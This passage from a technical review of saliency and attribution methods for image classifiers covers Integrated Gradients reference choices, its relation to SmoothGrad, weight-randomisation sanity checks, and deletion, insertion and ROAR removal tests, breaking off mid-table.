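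Shapley Integrated Gradients (2023) samples a set of references designed to imitate the coalitions in the Shapley value. Its usual abbreviation, SIG, also stands for Spectral Integrated Gradients, an unrelated method described below.

### A reference chosen by a principle

Tan proposed in 2023 to choose a reference image for which the network gives every class the same probability. Tan treats such an image as carrying no information, because the output has the highest possible entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Unlike filling the image with zeros, this rule doesn't depend on how the file encodes colour, and anyone can check whether an image meets it by running the network.

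But the rule doesn't identify a single image. A thousand probabilities that add up to one impose at most 999 conditions, while a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values to adjust. If any image satisfies the rule, a vast number of others usually will too, and some may contain visible objects. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same problem with their example of a microscope image that scores zero for "elephant". A second rule is needed to pick one of these images, and the explanation depends on that rule as well.

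*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* explains a tumour slide using samples from 30 slides of the opposite class as the reference. The paper's results don't show whether this reference helps, because every version of Integrated Gradients in the comparison used it. With CLAM, a widely used slide classifier, the new method scored 0.950 on one of the paper's two metrics, against 0.891 for ordinary Integrated Gradients and 0.893 for plain gradients, which need no reference. The gain over ordinary Integrated Gradients comes from changing the score being explained to the squared distance between the slide's logits and the reference's logits. This distance cannot distinguish a move towards "tumour" from a move away from it.

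Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, generate a healthy version of the patient's own scan, called a counterfactual:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a scan into a short code and reconstructs the scan from it.
2. Encode the patient's scan.
3. Adjust the code in small steps until the classifier is confident that the decoded scan is normal.
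4. Use that decoded scan as the reference image in ordinary Integrated Gradients.

The test images were pressure maps of the oesophagus during swallowing, chest X-rays with a collapsed lung, and brain scans with tumours. The table shows how well the attributions separate pixels inside the marked disease region from those outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Reference | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
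|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Ones | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Blurred copy | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Uniform noise | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 50 training images (Expected Gradients) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| One counterfactual | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 counterfactuals, averaged | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Counterfactuals helped most with the oesophagus, where low pressure can be a sign of disease, so a reference of all zeros looks diseased. They made almost no difference on the brain scans, where most tumours are bright and zeros work well. On the chest X-rays, a single counterfactual did worse than a reference of all zeros or all ones. Geiger and colleagues report that their autoencoder sometimes failed to produce realistic healthy scans, especially for the chest X-rays.

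They count it as an advantage that the attributions concentrate on the diseased region, but this could also hide a fault in the classifier. Suppose the classifier relies partly on a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans. If the counterfactual keeps the marker, the marker's difference factor is zero, so it receives zero attribution however much the classifier uses it. The score for overlap with the diseased region would then rise even though the explanation was less faithful.

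### A different path

Blur Integrated Gradients (2020) replaces both the reference image and the path, and the user has to choose the strength of the first blur. Kim and colleagues found that the method's maps tend to follow the outlines of objects.

Guided Integrated Gradients (2021) keeps the reference but at each step changes only the pixels with the smallest gradients, to avoid the steep, noisy parts of the score. Myana and colleagues object that steep gradients may also carry information. The results are mixed. With ResNet18, Kim and colleagues measured a DiffID of 0.251 for the guided path on ImageNet, against 0.159 for the straight path. On photographs of cats and dogs, the guided path scored 0.363 and the straight path 0.379.

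Local path integration (2023) uses much shorter paths, with references drawn from the neighbourhood of the image. The user has to choose the size of that neighbourhood, much as a user of SmoothGrad has to choose the noise level.

#### Spectral Integrated Gradients

Kim and colleagues argue that the straight path produces noisy maps because it adds fine texture and overall structure at the same rate. Their method, Spectral Integrated Gradients, adds the structure first. For each colour channel, it subtracts the reference from the picture, then uses singular value decomposition to write the resulting grid of differences as a sum of simpler grids called components. Each component has a strength $\sigma_i$, and the strongest components usually contain the large shapes.

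The path fades the components in from strongest to weakest. Component $i$ starts to appear at position $s_i$ and is complete at $s_i+\omega$, where

$$s_i = (1-\omega)\left(1-\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

The overlap $\omega$ is 0.4 by default. At each of 200 steps, the method multiplies every pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel since the previous step and adds up the results.

For example, a four-pixel picture with values of 0.8 and 0.4 in the top row and 0.4 and 0 in the bottom row has two components, with strengths of 0.97 and 0.17. On the path from a black reference to this picture, the stronger component fades in over the first 40%, and the weaker one between about 50% and 90%.

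| Position on the path | Top left | Top right and bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 40% | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |

The bottom right pixel is black in both the picture and the reference, but it brightens to 0.14 along the path and then darkens again. It can therefore receive credit, which it never could on a straight path. This partly removes the blindness to the reference colour, although the paper doesn't present this as a benefit.

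It can also give a pixel negative credit even if brightening that pixel never lowers the score. This can happen because the top left pixel overshoots to 0.82 and comes back, so the path doubles back like the one in Lundstrom and colleagues' counterexample. Kim and colleagues write that their method preserves the "full axiomatic guarantees" of Integrated Gradients. It does preserve completeness and the other axioms they discuss, but not non-decreasing positivity.

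The method had the highest DiffID in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network. On ImageNet with ResNet18, it scored 0.342, compared with 0.312 for Blur Integrated Gradients, and took only 16% longer than integrating along the straight path. Its score also varied less across three reference images, with a range of 0.032 instead of 0.147.

The new choices affect the scores, though. Raising $\omega$ from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the score on the cats and dogs from 0.521 to 0.363, which is below the straight path's score. Replacing the decomposition with a discrete cosine transform, another standard way to separate coarse structure from fine detail, lowered the average over all nine combinations from 0.405 to 0.273. Explaining logits instead of probabilities lowered it by 0.129.

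#### FRInGe

FRInGe, the method by Martino and Tschiatschek, combines Tan's equal probabilities with a new path. It first computes a route for the network's output, from the prediction for the photograph to equal probabilities for all classes. This is the shortest route under Fisher–Rao geometry, a standard way to measure distance between probability distributions. Taking the square root of every probability places the prediction on a sphere, where the shortest route follows a great circle. With two classes, the halfway point between probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5 is 0.82, whereas averaging them would give 0.745.

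The method then alters the photograph in small steps so that the network's output follows this route. The final image is the reference, and the method adds up the gradients of the logit along the way. Many images satisfy Tan's rule, and the search solves this problem by settling on one of them. But the search may stop before the probabilities are equal, in which case the attributions explain the difference from an image that isn't neutral.

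The search needs several settings, including limits on the size of each step and two penalties that keep the changes smooth. Without these penalties, the photograph developed speckles, and the insertion scores were lower on all six networks tested. The explanation therefore depends on an assumption about what images should look like, as well as the principle of equal probabilities.

These are some of the results for Inception-v3:

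| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Magnitude-aligned insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.647 | 0.271 | 0.673 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.690 | 0.206 | 0.660 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.758 | 0.174 | 0.735 |
| FRInGe | 0.709 | 0.240 | 0.761 |

Magnitude-aligned insertion also checks whether the size of the attributions matches the change in the network's confidence. FRInGe scored best on that measure, but SmoothGrad beat it on deletion, and Blur Integrated Gradients beat it on both ordinary tests. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that Blur Integrated Gradients may have an advantage because the tests hide pixels by blurring them. FRInGe also had an advantage because they tuned its settings on a combination of insertion, deletion and one other measure.

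### Dividing the score differently on the same path

The remaining proposals keep the reference and the straight path. At each step they measure how much the score changed, and divide that change among the pixels by a new rule. Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) divides it in proportion to the squared gradients. Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients, the method by Myana and colleagues, gives pixel $i$ the share

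$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

where $g_i$ is the pixel's gradient and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. They derive this formula by asking for the most even shares that still favour pixels with large gradients. The temperature decides how even the shares are.

Suppose the score rises by 0.1 in one step, and three pixels have gradients of 2, 1 and 0.

| Rule | Gradient 2 | Gradient 1 | Gradient 0 |
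|---|---|---|---|
| IDGI | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Entropy-regularised, $\tau=0.5$ | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Entropy-regularised, $\tau=3$ | 0.061 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Entropy-regularised, $\tau=30$ | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.031 |

At $\tau=3$, the value that Myana and colleagues recommend, the third pixel gets 16% of the credit although it has no effect on the score. The method therefore violates the dummy axiom. If no gradient in an image exceeds 0.17, all the shares at that step are within about 1% of each other.

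Neither rule uses the difference factor. In the two-pixel picture, the gradients are +1 and −1, so their squares are equal and each pixel gets 0.4. This is true for a black, white or mid-grey reference, so the dependence on colour disappears. But it is also true for a reference of (0.9, 0.9), where only the object differs between the two pictures, so the background still gets half the credit. These methods depend less on the reference partly because they no longer measure how much changing each pixel contributed.

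They can't show evidence against a class in the usual way either, because every share has the same sign as the change in the score. When the score rises, even a pixel that reduced the increase gets positive credit.

Myana and colleagues tested the methods on six ImageNet networks. These are their results for ResNet101:

| Method | Insertion | Overlap with the object | Change in the map after a small change to the image |
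|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 | 0.078 | 0.687 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.129 | 0.139 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Entropy-regularised | 0.489 | 0.162 | 0.00009 |

IDGI and the entropy-regularised method have nearly the same insertion scores, as expected, since both rank pixels by squared gradient at each step. The gain in overlap with the object is more interesting, because IDGI assigns most of the attribution to a few isolated pixels.

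The last column exaggerates the gain in stability. It measures absolute change, so a method that gives every pixel a tiny and nearly equal share does well automatically. By that measure, the new method is about 8,000 times as stable as Integrated Gradients, but it is about 28 times as stable when the change is measured relative to the size of the map.

The entropy-regularised method still depends on the reference for some networks. When Myana and colleagues replaced the black reference with Gaussian noise, the overlap with the object barely changed for ResNet101 but fell from 0.132 to 0.032 for EVA-02, a transformer.

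### Who chose the tests

Researchers usually choose, and sometimes design, the metrics used to evaluate their own method. Only two of the papers with new experiments include SmoothGrad in the same tests.

| Proposal | SmoothGrad in the same tests? | Link between the method and its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual references | No | Some deletion tests fill in pixels from the counterfactual |
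| Contrastive Integrated Gradients | No | The paper introduces both metrics, which start from opposite-class samples, like the method |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | No | Existing metrics, including tests without deletion |
| FRInGe | Yes | Settings tuned on some of the same metrics |
| Entropy-regularised | Yes | The paper adapts two noise metrics, and its method leads on both |

The two papers that include SmoothGrad rank it differently on insertion. Martino and Tschiatschek found that it beat Integrated Gradients for both Inception-v3 and ResNet-18, while Myana and colleagues found that it came last for all six of their networks. The networks differ, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but neither ranking can be taken as general.

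### Conventions that can fail a check

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* introduces a distribution of reference images, then asks, "Have we simply postponed the problem?" The same question applies to the other proposals, which may replace the choice of a reference image with the choice of a generative model, an overlap or a temperature.

Cui and Fan would see little need to reduce dependence on a single reference image. They prefer a black image but allow any reference, provided that the user reads the result as an explanation of the difference from that reference. They judge an explanation by how closely it satisfies completeness, which cannot distinguish between references.

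A better reply to the objection is that some conventions rest on claims that could be false. If a researcher calls a reference "this patient's scan without the disease", a radiologist can look at it and disagree. Because such claims can be checked, Geiger and colleagues could tell that some of their chest X-ray counterfactuals were poor. A black image can't be checked this way, because nobody claims that it shows a healthy patient.

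Expected Gradients uses real training photographs as references, but which photographs to use depends on what the user wants to know. For a photograph of a goldfinch, references drawn from all of ImageNet help explain why its goldfinch score is higher than an average photograph's. If the references are limited to other small birds, the method instead explains what distinguishes the goldfinch from similar species.

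A path could also be checked against data, by judging whether the images along it look realistic. Enhanced Integrated Gradients and Manifold Integrated Gradients use generative models to keep the path among realistic images. In Kim and colleagues' tests on ImageNet with ResNet18, they had DiffID scores of 0.150 and 0.160, little or no better than the straight path's 0.159. The spectral path scored 0.342, but the paper that proposed it acknowledges that the argument for the path's order doesn't establish faithfulness, and relies on test results for that. Myana and colleagues also set their temperature by experiment.

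## How the two methods are related, and what multiplying by the image does

Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many reference images. If each reference is the photograph plus Gaussian noise, the method takes its gradients at noisy copies of the photograph, as SmoothGrad does. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out this connection and describes the two methods as quite similar. They use nearly the same gradients but multiply them by different things, so SmoothGrad measures slope while Expected Gradients, with these references, measures curvature.

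### Noisy copies as reference images

Let the reference be $x' = x+\varepsilon$, where the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference factor $x_i - x_i'$ is then $-\varepsilon_i$. The blend at position $\alpha$ is $x+(1-\alpha)\varepsilon$, which is the photograph with weaker noise. Averaging over the noise and the path gives

$$A_i = \mathbb E\left[-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x+(1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)\right]$$

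The article compares this with a version of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by the noisy image:

$$B_i = \mathbb E\left[(x_i+\varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x+\varepsilon)\right]$$

It notes two differences. SmoothGrad multiplies by the noisy image instead of by the noise alone, and it takes every gradient at full noise instead of at points along the path. (The article's version of the first formula leaves out the minus sign, which makes no difference to a map of absolute values.)

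The multiplier matters more than the article suggests. By Stein's lemma, which linked SmoothGrad to regression earlier, the average of the noise times a function equals $\sigma^2$ times the function's average slope. In $A_i$ the function is already a slope, so the result is the slope of a slope, or curvature:

$$A_i = -\sigma^2\,\mathbb E\left[(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i^2}\big(x+(1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)\right] \approx -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i^2}(x)$$

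The approximation holds when the score is smooth and the noise is weak. The factor of one half is the average of $1-\alpha$. For a ReLU network, the curvature is that of the blurred score.

For the score $f(x)=x^2$, the second derivative is 2, so $A=-\sigma^2$. Completeness gives the same answer, because the image's score minus the average score of the references is $x^2-(x^2+\sigma^2)=-\sigma^2$. SmoothGrad gives $2x$ for the same score.

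The table compares three scores for a pixel with a value of 0.8 and noise of 0.1.

| Score | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad times input ($B$) | Integrated Gradients with noisy references ($A$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 1.60 | 1.30 | −0.01 |
| $2x$ | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0 |
| $\lvert x-0.8\rvert$ | 0 | 0.08 | −0.08 |

When the score is a weighted sum of pixels, Integrated Gradients with noisy references assigns zero to every pixel, while SmoothGrad recovers the weights exactly. In the last row, the score is a V-shaped function of the pixel's value, and the pixel is at the minimum. Signed SmoothGrad misses the pixel's effect there, but Integrated Gradients with noisy references detects it.

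Stein's lemma also explains the middle column. It shows that $B_i$ equals $x_i$ times the SmoothGrad value plus $\sigma^2$ times the average curvature. Only the second term, which is usually smaller, is related to $A_i$, and it has the opposite sign.

By completeness, the attributions $A_i$ add up to the photograph's score minus the average score of its noisy copies. The map therefore shows how much each pixel contributes to the average drop in score caused by the noise, which is not what SmoothGrad measures.

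With a finite number of draws, the two maps can still look alike. The article used 500 draws for its figures, which for the score $2x$ leaves a random error of about 0.009 around the true value of zero, nearly as large as the correct answer for $x^2$. The error is proportional to the slope, so a map of absolute values can show bright pixels where the slopes are steep even though the exact answer there is zero. The article also keeps the noisy references within the valid pixel range. A black pixel's reference can then only be brighter than the pixel, so the noise no longer averages to zero and even the exact answer depends partly on the slope.

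With noisy references, the difference factor accounts for almost all of the difference between the two methods. Without it, $A_i$ is the average gradient at copies of the image with noise levels spread evenly from 0 to $\sigma$, which is signed SmoothGrad averaged over those noise levels.

### SmoothGrad on top of Integrated Gradients

To combine SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients, a program keeps one reference image, computes an Integrated Gradients map for each noisy copy of the photograph, and averages the maps. With 50 copies and 50 steps along each path, this takes 2,500 backward passes. Smilkov and colleagues found the combined maps more visually coherent than those from Integrated Gradients alone. In a random sample of 200 images, they also judged plain SmoothGrad more coherent than plain Integrated Gradients.

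Averaging Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of a photograph gives attributions that add up to the copies' average score minus the reference's score. For example, if the classifier gives the photograph a probability of 0.99, the noisy copies an average of 0.80 and the reference zero, the attributions add up to 0.80 rather than the 0.99 that completeness requires for the photograph.

Adding noise doesn't fix the blindness to the reference colour either. A black pixel with a black reference has a difference factor equal to its noise, which is as often negative as positive. If the score rises at a constant rate as that pixel brightens, the pixel's credits average to zero. The average can differ from zero only if that rate changes.

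Many benchmarks test this combination, sometimes in place of plain SmoothGrad. A result labelled "SmoothGrad" may therefore include a difference factor. If it does, it measures contributions and depends on a reference image.

### How the image gets into the map

Multiplying by the difference between the image and the reference turns the score's sensitivity to each pixel into that pixel's contribution, but it also makes the image's own pattern appear in the map. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score has a slope of 0.5 with respect to each.

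| Reference | Attributions |
|---|---|
| Black | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 |
| White | −0.05, −0.05, −0.45, −0.45 |
| Mid-grey | 0.20, 0.20, −0.20, −0.20 |

The network treats all four pixels the same, yet the first two maps have a sharp edge in the middle. With a mid-grey reference, the edge disappears when the map shows absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues warned in 2017 that a black and white edge in the picture can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none, so they showed their results both with and without multiplication by the image.

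These attributions are correct, because the bright pixels did contribute nine times as much relative to black as the dark ones. But a viewer who sees the outline of a boat in the map may conclude that the network recognised the boat by its outline, even though the map would show some of that outline whatever the network did.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the strength of this effect without a network. They multiplied ImageNet pictures by two unrelated sets of random numbers. The two products looked alike because the picture dominated both. Real gradients often look like noise, so multiplying them by the picture could give a map that mostly shows the picture.

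### Replacing the trained weights

The main experiment in the same paper tested whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. If a map for a trained network looks the same as one for a network with random weights, it can't help an engineer find out what training did.

Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random ones in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the first. At every stage they computed new maps and compared them with the original ones using several measures. One was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They calculated it once with signed and once with absolute values. Another was structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows.

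The plain gradient maps changed, but the Integrated Gradients maps still looked like the original. In the map of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape was visible even after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The absolute rank correlation also stayed high, as did SSIM, which was computed without taking absolute values. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Gradient times input, which multiplies the gradient at the photograph by the photograph, behaved the same way.

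Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the ReLUs, did worst. Its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Randomising one layer at a time gave similar results for all these methods.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until the networks had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Many signs flipped in the Integrated Gradients maps, but the shape of the handwritten digit was still clear. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) reports that gradient and SmoothGrad maps also passed both tests on a Minecraft-playing network.

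The signed and absolute rank correlations diverge because of the difference factor. With a black reference, this factor is never negative, so the sign of each attribution comes entirely from the network, while its size depends on both the network and the image. Changing the network's weights scrambles the signs but leaves the image's contribution to the sizes unchanged.

### Black pixels and rank correlation

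An earlier version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, found absolute rank correlations of nearly 1 on handwritten digits. Two Google researchers, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), objected in *A Note about*, where they traced much of that correlation to black pixels. Sundararajan is also the first author of the Integrated Gradients paper.

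About 80% of a typical digit image is black. With a black reference, Integrated Gradients gives all of those pixels exactly zero for every network, so any two maps agree on them. If a fraction $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other values are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation for a large image works out as

$$r = \frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2}$$

At $p=0.8$ this is 0.98, so two maps with nothing else in common look almost identical by this measure.

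Sundararajan and Taly then compared only the pixels that were not black. The absolute correlation fell sharply once the output layer was randomized and levelled off at around 0.4. Multiplying the digits by random numbers gave a correlation of 0.424, so the remaining agreement was about as much as the image alone would produce. The signed correlation fell to zero.

They also noted that the attributions of a randomised network add up to nearly zero, because the score for the original label collapses. The rescaling hides this in a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues agree that such totals can't usually be seen in a map, and argue that the totals therefore won't change how people perceive it. Both points seem right, since an engineer who added up the attributions would notice the problem, but most people look only at the picture.

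### Removing the difference factor

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation directly by running Integrated Gradients with and without the difference factor. They randomised an Inception network from the top down, with ten random draws for each layer. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third layer on, and SSIM was almost half its value with the factor. The signed rank correlation was close to zero for both versions once the last layer was randomised.

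The same contrast appeared when the labels of handwritten digits were shuffled. The digit was still visible in maps that included multiplication by the image, both for plain Integrated Gradients and for its combination with SmoothGrad, but almost no trace of it remained without the multiplication.

The effect was much weaker for text. In BERT, a language model trained to classify the sentiment of sentences, both versions changed when the weights were randomised. Each word enters such a network as a long list of numbers, and the explanation adds up the attributions over that list, so positive and negative values largely cancel. Such a list also has no recognisable outline.

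The evidence that the factor makes the picture appear in the map is therefore good, although it comes from few images (one for the main comparison and ten for a check). Without the factor, however, the result is an average slope, which no longer satisfies completeness or measures contributions. In the two-pixel detector of dark objects, it gives the background +1 and the object −1 for every reference image. Black and white references therefore no longer disagree, but the map no longer shows how much of the score came from the background. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the two versions, which seems better than replacing one with the other.

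Edges can also appear in a map without the difference factor. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies a single random 3 by 3 filter across the image, passes each result through a ReLU, and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. It is constant in smooth areas, where the same ReLUs are active everywhere, and changes at edges, where the pattern of active ReLUs changes. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps of this untrained network therefore show edges without being multiplied by the image.

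### Does the test measure what it should?

One objection is that the correct maps for a trained network and a random one may be similar. A digit image contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map for either network might highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks that avoid this problem. In one, they split the classes into two groups, joined a small photograph from each, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Maps for the random network highlighted both photographs, but maps for the trained network highlighted only the espresso.

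This happened with both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation, so the method that had failed worst now passed. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the earlier failure may come from the task rather than the method. Their examples show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training, but are less reassuring for someone debugging an ordinary ImageNet classifier, because the maps didn't change in that setting. Yona and Greenfeld did not test SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients.

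*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an opposite example, in which noise is scattered over digit images and the brightness of the noise encodes the label. The maps for a network with over 99% accuracy looked just like those for a random network. Similar maps are correct here because the useful information is spread over the whole image.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two more technical problems. The first is that noise scores well on the test. SSIM is close to zero whenever two maps are unrelated, so a "method" that ignores the network and returns new random numbers each time gets a nearly perfect score. In Adebayo and colleagues' calibration, the average SSIM between gradient maps and pure noise was 0.00027. Raw gradients are noisy, so part of their good result may come from the noise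 rather than from dependence on the weights.

The second problem is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. The lower layers still respond more strongly to some parts of the picture than to others, and random weights above them tend to preserve the difference. Suppose two groups of neurons are equally large, but one has activations ten times as strong. By the paper's formula, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. In ResNet-34, the shortcuts between layers carry so much of the signal that randomising one late layer barely changed the map. The network's outputs before and after randomisation were also clearly correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed similar.

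Binder and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the weights, but recommend using the randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check. Once two methods have passed, a lower similarity score doesn't make one of them better. As further evidence, they report that Guided Backpropagation, which does badly on that test, beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients in a test that blurred the highest-ranked regions.

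### Newer versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove the advantage that noisy maps have. Their first version of the test averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomises the network from the bottom up. SSIM rose strongly for gradient and SmoothGrad maps, meaning they did worse, and barely changed for Guided Backpropagation.

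However, the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18. If the averaging removed most of the noise, noise explains only a small part of the differences between methods. The averaging is also the same procedure as SmoothGrad, so the new test of the gradient is in effect a test of SmoothGrad. The researchers acknowledge that this blurs the distinction between the gradient and SmoothGrad.

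Their second version sorts the attributions into bins instead of comparing maps. It measures how evenly the attributions are spread over the bins (their entropy) and checks whether the entropy rises when all the weights become random. The ranking of methods changed a lot, and no method consistently ranked first. Guided Backpropagation moved above both gradient and SmoothGrad, and in some settings SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a map of random numbers.

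This version also has a weakness, because it ignores where the attributions are. If randomising the network moved every bright pixel from the boat to the water but kept the same set of values, the entropy would stay the same and the test would show no change.

Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the tests themselves by checking whether the scores stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in different settings and the new ones scored between 0.53 and 0.74, a modest improvement. All the methods they examined changed at least somewhat when the weights were randomized, so they all passed the yes-or-no check.

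Researchers can also change a method to suit the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) still multiplies by the image, but it computes gradients for every class, lets the classes compete for each pixel, and sets irrelevant pixels to zero. With this change, gradient times input passes the sanity checks. This may be because the competition removes pixels that matter to other classes. But in a random network the winning class at each pixel is largely arbitrary, so the competition would also set random pixels to zero, and that alone would lower SSIM.

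Researchers still use randomisation in 2026, usually as one check among several. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomised every weight at once, which avoids the problem of leaving lower layers intact. It used 100 ImageNet images to show that its maps were not just edge detection. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised only the last three layers of VGG16 and, citing the known shortcomings, called the result a complementary diagnostic.

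The most useful change for Integrated Gradients comes from *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting. It compares the trained network's map with maps from five randomised networks, and compares both kinds of map with the input. If both resemble the input, they probably resemble each other because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and the reference. The same comparison would be easy to add for photographs.

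### Reading a pass or a failure

SmoothGrad passes the checks, so it doesn't have the serious fault of producing maps that don't depend on the trained weights. Passing is little evidence that the maps highlight the right pixels, because a map of random numbers would pass too. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

Integrated Gradients passes the randomisation test when the maps are compared by signed rank correlation, but it fails by eye, by absolute rank correlation and by SSIM, even when SSIM keeps the signs. A method that measures contributions will inevitably produce somewhat similar maps before and after randomisation. If a classifier were a weighted sum of pixels, the correct contributions would be $w_i(x_i-x_i')$ before randomisation and $w_i'(x_i-x_i')$ after it, where $w_i'$ are the random weights. Both maps contain the factor $(x_i-x_i')$,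 so their absolute values will usually be correlated even though both maps are exactly right. The signed correlation of zero shows that the attributions depend on the weights, but noise would also produce a correlation of zero, so this pass is no stronger as evidence for the method than SmoothGrad's pass.

The failure matters most for people who look at heatmaps. An engineer who sees a boat's outline in an absolute-value map from Integrated Gradients should first multiply the difference between the photograph and the reference by random numbers and display the result the same way. If the boat is just as clear there, its outline in the first map is no evidence that the classifier used the boat.

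## Removal tests: deleting the pixels a method ranks highest

Randomising a network's weights can show that a map depends on the network, but not that the bright pixels mattered to the prediction. Removal tests check this more directly by deleting pixels in the order a map ranks them and recording how the classifier's score or accuracy changes. *Back to the Baseline* describes two of them, deletion and insertion, as the most popular measures of faithfulness.

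### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test replaces pixels with a fill value, such as black, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the class score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score drops early. Suppose the logit for "boat" starts at 10 and the test deletes a quarter of the pixels at a time. Deleting in one map's order takes the logit to 4, 2, 1 and 0, for a total of 7, while another map's order takes it to 9, 7, 3 and 0, for a total of 19. The first map does better on this test because its total is lower.

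An insertion test starts with a picture made only of fill and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. Here a higher total is better. Restoring the top 10% gives the same picture as deleting the bottom 90%, so insertion is equivalent to deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first and reading the results in reverse order.

A map can do well on the insertion test and badly on the deletion test. Suppose a network recognises a bicycle from either wheel alone. A map that gives all its credit to the front wheel does very well on insertion, because restoring that wheel is enough, but badly on deletion, because the back wheel is still visible after the front one is removed.

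### Pictures unlike the training data

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's score may fall because the image is unusual rather than because the deleted pixels mattered. This was one reason Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted removal tests.

Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with a constant colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on pictures altered in the same way, and these reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network couldn't use it.

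The strangeness of the altered images can also hide differences between methods. When Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the top-ranked pixels of ImageNet pictures, VGG-16's output changed about as much for several saliency methods as it did for random deletion. They think random deletion disrupts the network more because it scatters isolated black dots across the picture instead of leaving a compact hole. They therefore deleted the lowest-ranked pixels instead and looked for the method whose deletions changed the output least. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a map can still score well if the pixels it ranks lowest are ones whose deletion leaves few artificial edges.

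### ROAR: retraining on the damaged pictures

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a ResNet-50 and compute a saliency map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training pictures, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test pictures.
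4. Repeat the training five times and average the accuracies.

The new network was trained on images with average-coloured gaps, so test images with such gaps resemble its training data. If its accuracy is still low, the deleted pixels must have held information that the network could not get from the remaining ones. Lower accuracy is therefore a better result for the method.

The experiment covered ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds), and required 540 damaged datasets. Integrated Gradients used a black reference image and 25 steps. These are the accuracies, in per cent, after deleting the top-ranked 90% of pixels:

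| Ranking | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random order | 68.4 | 38.1 |
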